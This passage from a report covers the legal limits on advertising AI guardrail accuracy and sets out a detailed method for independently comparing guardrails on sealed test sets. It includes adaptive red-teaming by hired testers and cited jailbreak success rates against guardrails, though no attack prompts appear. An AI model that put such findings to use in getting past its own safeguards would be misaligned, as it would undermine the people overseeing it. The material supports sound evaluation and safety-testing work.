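| "Misses fewer than one attack in 100,000" | No misses in 10,000 attempts | Yes; the test supports a limit of only about 30 in 100,000 |
| "Average F1 of 90 on seven test sets", with a note that the setting varied | No single setting averages more than 86 | Perhaps, if buyers are likely to miss the note |
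| "Blocked 98% of the attacks in test T, at a 1% false-positive rate" | Much lower recall on nine other tests | Doubtful |

The last claim is the hardest to challenge because it is accurate and explicit about its limits. The FTC holds companies responsible for what an advertisement reasonably implies as well as what it states, so it could argue that buyers take test T as a guide to ordinary use. The maker would reply that it had named the test and promised nothing more. A maker can therefore lower its legal risk by describing the chosen test precisely, without disclosing the other nine results.

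The cases are also weak precedents. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive, and each settlement binds only the company that agreed to it. A score in a research paper about a free model may not count as advertising until a company uses it to sell something. But the rules do seem to cover claims made to business customers, since Evolv's buyers included school districts and Pieces' buyers were hospitals.

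### Contracts that restrict testing

Licence terms that forbid publishing benchmark results are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s DeWitt published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle then began forbidding customers from publishing benchmarks without its permission. A company with that power can approve good results and refuse bad ones. Buyers would then see a biased selection even if every tester were independent and careful.

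Other terms prevent the test itself. Some bar competitors from using a service, and some bar attempts to get around its protections, which any test with realistic attacks involves. Young left out commercial guardrails for that reason. A ban on competitors would also limit re-testing, because competitors ran all four of the direct re-tests of makers' figures described earlier. The guardrails in those re-tests were open models, so competitors could test them.

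Some terms are less strict. As of 2025, Amazon's general cloud terms let customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed everything needed to repeat the tests and allowed Amazon to benchmark their products in return.

Makers have good reasons to want some control over testing. A tester may use the wrong settings, as may have happened with NVIDIA's guardrail in Young's study, or test a version that customers no longer run. A rival may design an unfair test. Publishing failures can also help attackers, and Evolv told BBC News that it did not want to give the public "a blueprint of how to get around" its scanners. These reasons support conditions on publication better than they support a ban. A contract could require testers to state the version and settings and to show the maker their results before publication. Testers can also report a miss rate without the details an attacker would need,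 as BBC News did when it published the 42% figure but not the types of knife.

Courts do not always enforce such bans. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus maker Network Associates from using licence wording that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent, because the wording was deceptive. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews, including assessments of performance. It probably gives little protection to a company or university that signs the contract in its own name.

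### Protection for testers

In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts, provided the testers followed rules on disclosing their findings. The promise about accounts matters because a company can end a test by cutting off access, without going to court. For guardrails, testers would also need permission to publish error rates, including unflattering ones.

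Testers have limited legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law, but a company can still sue a tester for breach of contract. It is also unclear whether measuring how often a guardrail blocks harmless text counts as security research, since the tester is looking for false alarms rather than security flaws.

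### What AI laws require makers to disclose

The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to disclose accuracy. Under Article 15, the instructions for a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A general-purpose guardrail would not usually be a high-risk system by itself. If a company built one into a high-risk system, the instructions would have to state the whole system's accuracy, but not necessarily the guardrail's own recall or false-positive rate. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but that documentation is for regulators and need not be public.

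California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside parties to check that those safeguards work. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This could cover an exaggerated claim about a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. The law does not prescribe a metric or require an error rate for any filter, and it does not apply to companies that make only guardrails.

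According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the FTC proposed in July to treat undisclosed changes to a model's outputs as potentially deceptive. If that approach covered guardrails, a developer might have to tell users that a filter alters or blocks answers, but not how often the filter is wrong.

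## How to run an independent comparison of guardrails

A useful comparison would test every guardrail at the same false-positive rate and on the same prompts, which no maker had seen. The testers would publish their plan beforehand. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison yet. Official guidance also has a gap, because a best-practice document on AI evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

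Most of the parts needed for an independent comparison exist, though. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) and *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) propose sealed exams for AI models, and much of their design would also work for guardrails. Cruz and Aji have not tried their exam, and Wohnig and colleagues have built only a prototype. A full guardrail comparison takes nine steps. Suppose a testing group follows them to compare three fictional products, Tarn, Holt and Weir, for insurers whose chatbots answer questions about claims.

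### 1. Fix the use and the policy

The group first writes down what a guardrail must stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn a general rule into a specific requirement and to state which attackers they have in mind. In the example, the guardrail must stop messages and attached documents that try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's claim or approve a payment. The attackers are customers and fraudsters with no inside knowledge. The group also decides borderline cases in advance, and classes a customer's question about how insurers detect fraud, for instance, as harmless.

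A narrow policy gives a clear answer, but to fewer buyers. Choosing where to run the test involves a similar trade-off. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a test inside a company's own systems comes closest to real use, but its results are hard to compare with another company's. A standard set-up makes results comparable but may differ from any real deployment. The group chooses a standard chatbot and lists the known ways it differs from the insurers' own chatbots.

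### 2. Choose the products and pin the versions

The group should choose products by a stated rule rather than invite makers to take part, because the makers who accept will be those confident in their products. The rule could be to test every product on sale to insurers on 1 March that screens both messages and attachments, drawing lots if there are too many. Testing the chosen products may require buying licences and negotiating over contracts that forbid testing. The report should name every eligible product that the group could not test and give the reason.

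Each maker can recommend settings before anyone outside the testing group sees a prompt. The testing group then records each guardrail's version and settings, and the date. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has a rule worth copying that lets a company advertise a result only for a system with the same instructions, model and safety features as the tested one. The company must present any altered system as untested.

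The group can keep a copy of an open model, but a cloud service may change during the test. Cruz and Aji suggest sending some items twice to detect this. They also suggest reporting cloud results separately as less certain. If the group repeats 300 prompts at the end and no verdict changes, up to 1% of verdicts could still have changed, by the rule of three.

### 3. Build a sealed test set

The number of harmful prompts depends on the smallest difference in recall that the group wants to detect. Suppose one product catches 90% and another 93%. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each product gets its own sample, the number of harmful prompts per product is

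n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. This gives about 1,350.

If both products see the same prompts, those that both catch or both miss say nothing about which is better. Let D be the share of prompts that exactly one product catches, and d the difference in recall. Then

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d².

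| Share of prompts that only one product catches | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 7% | 600 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 15.6% (unrelated errors) | 1,350 |

Using the same prompts for both products usually reduces the number needed, because an attack that gets past one product is more likely than average to get past the other. If the products have opposite weaknesses, D can exceed 15.6% and the group needs more prompts. The group cannot know D in advance, so it plans for 1,500.

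For harmless messages, the aim is to estimate a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That takes

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003²,

or about 4,200 messages. The group uses 5,000, and collects another 5,000 for setting thresholds.

People with no ties to the guardrails' makers write the harmful prompts. They should record the idea behind each prompt, because rewordings of the same idea are not fully independent. If results for rewordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,500 prompts made by wording 500 ideas three ways give about as much information as 750 independent prompts. The writers also search public datasets for near copies of their prompts.

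The harmless messages are a random sample from several insurers, with personal details removed. Because a random sample would contain few harmless messages that resemble attacks, the group adds 500 of these and reports the results on them separately.

Two people label each item without seeing each other's answer or any guardrail's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. At a minute per label, two labels for 12,000 items take 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. Writing 1,500 prompts at ten minutes each takes about six more weeks. Accurate labels matter most for the harmless messages, because ten attacks mislabeled as harmless among 5,000 messages could add 0.2 percentage points to a false-positive rate of 1%. Rechecking only the items on which a guardrail disagreed with the label would save time but increase every score, because it would correct the label errors that lower a guardrail's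 score and leave the ones that raise it.

Finally, the group encrypts the set of prompts and gives access to only a few people, none of whom works for a guardrail maker. Before testing, the group publishes a hash of the encrypted file. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered even one character of the file. Outsiders can later use it to check that the released prompts are the ones in that file.

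### 4. Register the plan

The plan specifies one main measure, because the choice of measure can decide which guardrail wins. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected six guardrails in turn to the same simulated household robot. Across five kinds of attack, RoboGuard failed to intervene an average of 82% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama Guard 3 Vision when it checked only the text of the instruction. But the robot carried out the harmful act at similar rates, in 24% of attempts with RoboGuard and 20% with Llama Guard.

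The testing group chooses recall at a 1% false-positive rate as its metric because recall does not depend on the chatbot behind the guardrail. It will make three comparisons, one for each pair of products, and will treat a difference as established only if its p-value is below 0.017, a third of the usual 0.05.

The plan also settles routine details that would otherwise be left to the group's discretion. The software retries once after a network failure. If a product times out, the group scores the result as what the product would do in service, which for all three is to let the message through. The group excludes nothing after seeing the results. If it finds a bug in the scoring software, it discloses the bug, fixes it and reruns every product, as Cruz and Aji recommend.

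Writing such a plan takes a few days. The bigger drawback is less flexibility, because the group must label anything interesting it notices later as exploratory.

### 5. Set the thresholds on separate data

For each product, the group finds the score that only 50 of the 5,000 threshold-setting messages exceed and freezes it as the threshold. The false-positive rate on the 5,000 test messages will typically differ from 1% by about 0.2 percentage points, because both samples are subject to chance.

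A matched comparison is harder if a product returns only a yes-or-no verdict. The group can then measure that product's false-positive rate on the threshold-setting messages and adjust the other products' thresholds to match it. This is fair, but it adds another comparison at a false-positive rate that may not suit the buyer.

### 6. Run every product on the same items

The group sends every item to all three products on the same day, in random order, using the same software. It also runs each product at its default settings, because many customers never change them. Running the products costs little compared with writing and labelling the prompts.

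| | Tarn | Holt | Weir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, default settings | 95.4% | 91.0% | 88.4% |
| False-positive rate, default settings | 6.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recall, matched thresholds | 84.6% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| False-positive rate, matched thresholds | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Harmless messages resembling attacks flagged, matched thresholds | 9% | 6% | 21% |

At default settings, Tarn catches the most attacks and Weir the fewest. At matched thresholds, the order reverses. Tarn's high recall comes from a default that flags one harmless message in 16. An insurer with 20,000 harmless messages a day would get about 1,240 false alarms a day at that setting, compared with roughly 200 at the matched threshold.

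Weir's lead over Holt is only 1.8 points, so the group needs to know whether it could be due to chance. It compares the two products' results on each of the 1,500 harmful prompts.

| | Holt caught it | Holt missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Weir caught it | 1,314 | 66 |
| Weir missed it | 39 | 81 |

The products disagreed on 105 prompts. If they were equally good, those disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the difference with its expected spread:

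z = (66 − 39) / √(66 + 39) = 2.63.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time, which is below the group's threshold of 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval for Weir's lead runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points. If the group had treated the paired results as two separate samples, the interval would have run from −0.2 to 3.8 points, and the group could not have ruled out a tie.

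Weir also raised slightly more false alarms, 55 to Holt's 46, so part of its lead could come from a looser threshold. As planned, the group checks this by raising Weir's threshold until it also flags 46 harmless messages. Weir then catches six fewer attacks, and its lead shrinks to 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.7. Weir still appears to be slightly ahead, though this check is less reliable than the main result because it sets a threshold on the test data.

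A buyer with many customers who ask about fraud or account security might still reasonably choose Holt, because Weir's 21% false-alarm rate on messages that resemble attacks could outweigh its lead of one or two points in recall.

### 7. Add attackers who adapt

The main test uses fixed prompts, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. The group therefore hires 12 experienced testers and gives each four goals, such as getting the chatbot to reveal a particular fictitious claim. Each tester gets 90 minutes per goal on each product and the same maximum number of attempts. Every product protects a copy of the same chatbot, with no real customer data. Testers learn as they go, so the group varies the order of the products, using each of the six possible orders twice.

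Readers can learn little from a test result unless they know how much effort went into breaking the guardrail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. A guardrail that withstands 90 minutes of attacks may fail after a week of them, so the group running the comparison states the time limit next to every result.

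In the example, testers reached 31 of 48 goals against Tarn, 27 against Weir and 17 against Holt, which puts Holt first. Fourteen goals succeeded only against Weir and four only against Holt, a split that chance would produce about 3% of the time. That would not meet the 1.7% standard, and the true uncertainty is larger because goals attempted by the same tester are not independent. The result is a good reason to test Holt and Weir further, but it does not replace the main measure, which the group registered before it knew the two parts of the test would disagree.

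This part of the test also takes the most work to extend. Each product requires 12 tester-days, so three require 36, whereas adding a product to the fixed test requires no new prompts or labels.

### 8. Publish every result and every deviation

A maker cannot withdraw once testing begins, even if its product does badly. For each product, the group fills in the reporting list based on STARD-AI. It also publishes a table with one row per item, giving the item's category, label and each product's score, but not the item's text. Anyone can then repeat the paired analysis or compare the products at another false-positive rate. Statisticians can also use the table to estimate how hard each item is, as NIST did with results from 22 language models.

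Unexpected problems are almost certain. Suppose 24 harmful attachments were too large for Tarn to read, and the plan had no rule for this. The group counts them as misses, because they would have reached the chatbot, and discloses the decision. It also reports that Tarn's recall is 84.6% with them and 86.0% without them. Tarn ranks last either way, but a reader who expects only small attachments can use the higher figure.

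Full disclosure takes time, and few testers manage it. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they checked.

### 9. Retest and retire exposed items

Each result should have an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a validity period and recommends revisiting a conclusion when the system changes. The group sets the period to end after six months or at the next major version, whichever comes first.

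An evaluator cannot simply reuse the same test. The maker of a cloud guardrail receives every prompt during the run, and a contract that forbids keeping them is hard to enforce. Even a maker that never sees the prompts can learn about them by submitting many versions of its guardrail and comparing the scores, as *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) warns.

Wohnig and colleagues say the fairest approach is to test all systems at the same time on secret questions and then discard the questions. This is expensive and makes results from different rounds hard to compare, so the platform they propose replaces only part of its question bank at a time.

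The group could write 1,000 new harmful prompts for each round and use 500 old ones, excluded from the main score, to check for leaks. At a recall of about 90%, the difference in recall between old and new prompts has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. The new prompts are probably harder if every product does worse on them, but if only one does, its maker may have trained it on the old prompts.

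It also helps to rerun one unchanged open guardrail in every round. A fall in its recall would show how much harder the new prompts are, and the group could allow for that when judging whether the other products had improved.

### Who should run it and who should pay

A single grant could pay for one comparison, but retests need steady money from a source that doesn't depend on the results.

| Model | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
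|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fee | All makers, at a flat rate | Regular income for retests | Makers may refuse to pay or try to control the rules |
| Public body | Taxpayers | No need to win makers' business | May test only products that makers submit |
| University consortium | Research funders | Free to choose its questions and publish | Grants end, and contracts may block access |

The best evidence for a pooled fee comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements,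 and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show that a pooled fee would work without the repeat measurements. A guardrail scheme should therefore use both. Makers would pay a flat fee into a common fund, the fund would assign a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat one result in five. Getting makers to take part is the harder problem, because they can decline to pay, while Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. The scheme would probably need large buyers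 or insurers to insist on tested products.

An industry body could run the fund, but its governance matters. AMTSO, the antivirus-testing body, draws its board from both testers and antivirus makers, which brings in expertise but also gives the companies under test a say in the rules. Agreement can also be slow. AMTSO formed in 2008 but didn't adopt its testing standard until 2018.

NIST has started something close to the public model. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that tests AI models on data the developers never see, and will publish named results with measures of uncertainty. The programme began in July with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics and video as the first subjects, so it does not cover guardrails so far. But outside groups can offer data and tasks, and a sealed guardrail test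 might fit. The main limitation is that NIST tests only the systems that owners submit, so the owner of a weak product could keep it out.

Universities have already produced several of the most useful re-tests of guardrails. They have less reason to please the makers, but research grants rarely pay for repeating the same test every six months. Writing good prompts also brings little academic credit. Cruz and Aji propose to change this by naming the prompt writers and making the released tasks citable.

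Combining these options looks more practical than relying on any one of them. Makers and large buyers could pay into the fund, a public body could hold the sealed set, and university groups could write and label the prompts. Cruz and Aji recommend dividing the work this way so that no group controls the whole process. Minor product updates could get a lighter check, modelled on the EU's product-safety rules. Under those rules, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, manufacturers of many products test against a common standard and declare the result themselves, while authorities make spot checks and can order recalls.

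### Objections

Critics of sealed tests object that outsiders cannot check them. A hash proves that nobody changed the prompts after sealing, but not that the prompts were good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that testers should disclose their procedures, credentials and validity checks, but need not disclose items still in use. Testers can publish the mix of topics and difficulty immediately, and the prompts once they are retired.

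Reviewers can also inspect a random sample of the prompts before the results come out. If 5% of the prompts are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The group then removes those 60 from the test, which shrinks the harmful set by only 4%. Until the group publishes the remaining prompts, buyers still have to trust it to some extent, but less than they now have to trust a maker that tests its own product.

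No single policy suits every buyer. A school would learn very little from a result for insurers, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that safety tests agree with each other much more about fraud than about privacy. The item-level table partly solves this problem, because a buyer can drop the categories that its own policy allows and recalculate the scores.

For products that accept a customer's written rules, the group could add a second policy that the makers have not seen and measure how well each product follows it. Suleymanov and colleagues treat this adaptability as a separate goal from accuracy, and *AdaGuard* (2026) tests it with a set of changing policies that human annotators helped validate. The group could reuse the same messages for each new policy but would need to label them again.

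Publishing the results could help attackers, so the group can report how often each product failed without showing the attacks that worked. It should send those attacks to the makers privately and give them a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, before publishing the scores. Later, it can release the retired prompts with the dangerous parts removed. If a maker fixes a weakness during that period, the group can test the new version, but it should still publish the original score beside the new one.

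Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting security flaws. The group should therefore ask each maker, before testing starts, for a named contact to receive private reports. If a maker does not answer, the group can still publish the score and withhold the attacks.

Attackers can already try out many of these products themselves, while most buyers cannot run a test of this size. Even a bare ranking shows attackers which product is weakest, but withholding it would mainly keep the weakness from the customers who need to fix or replace the product.
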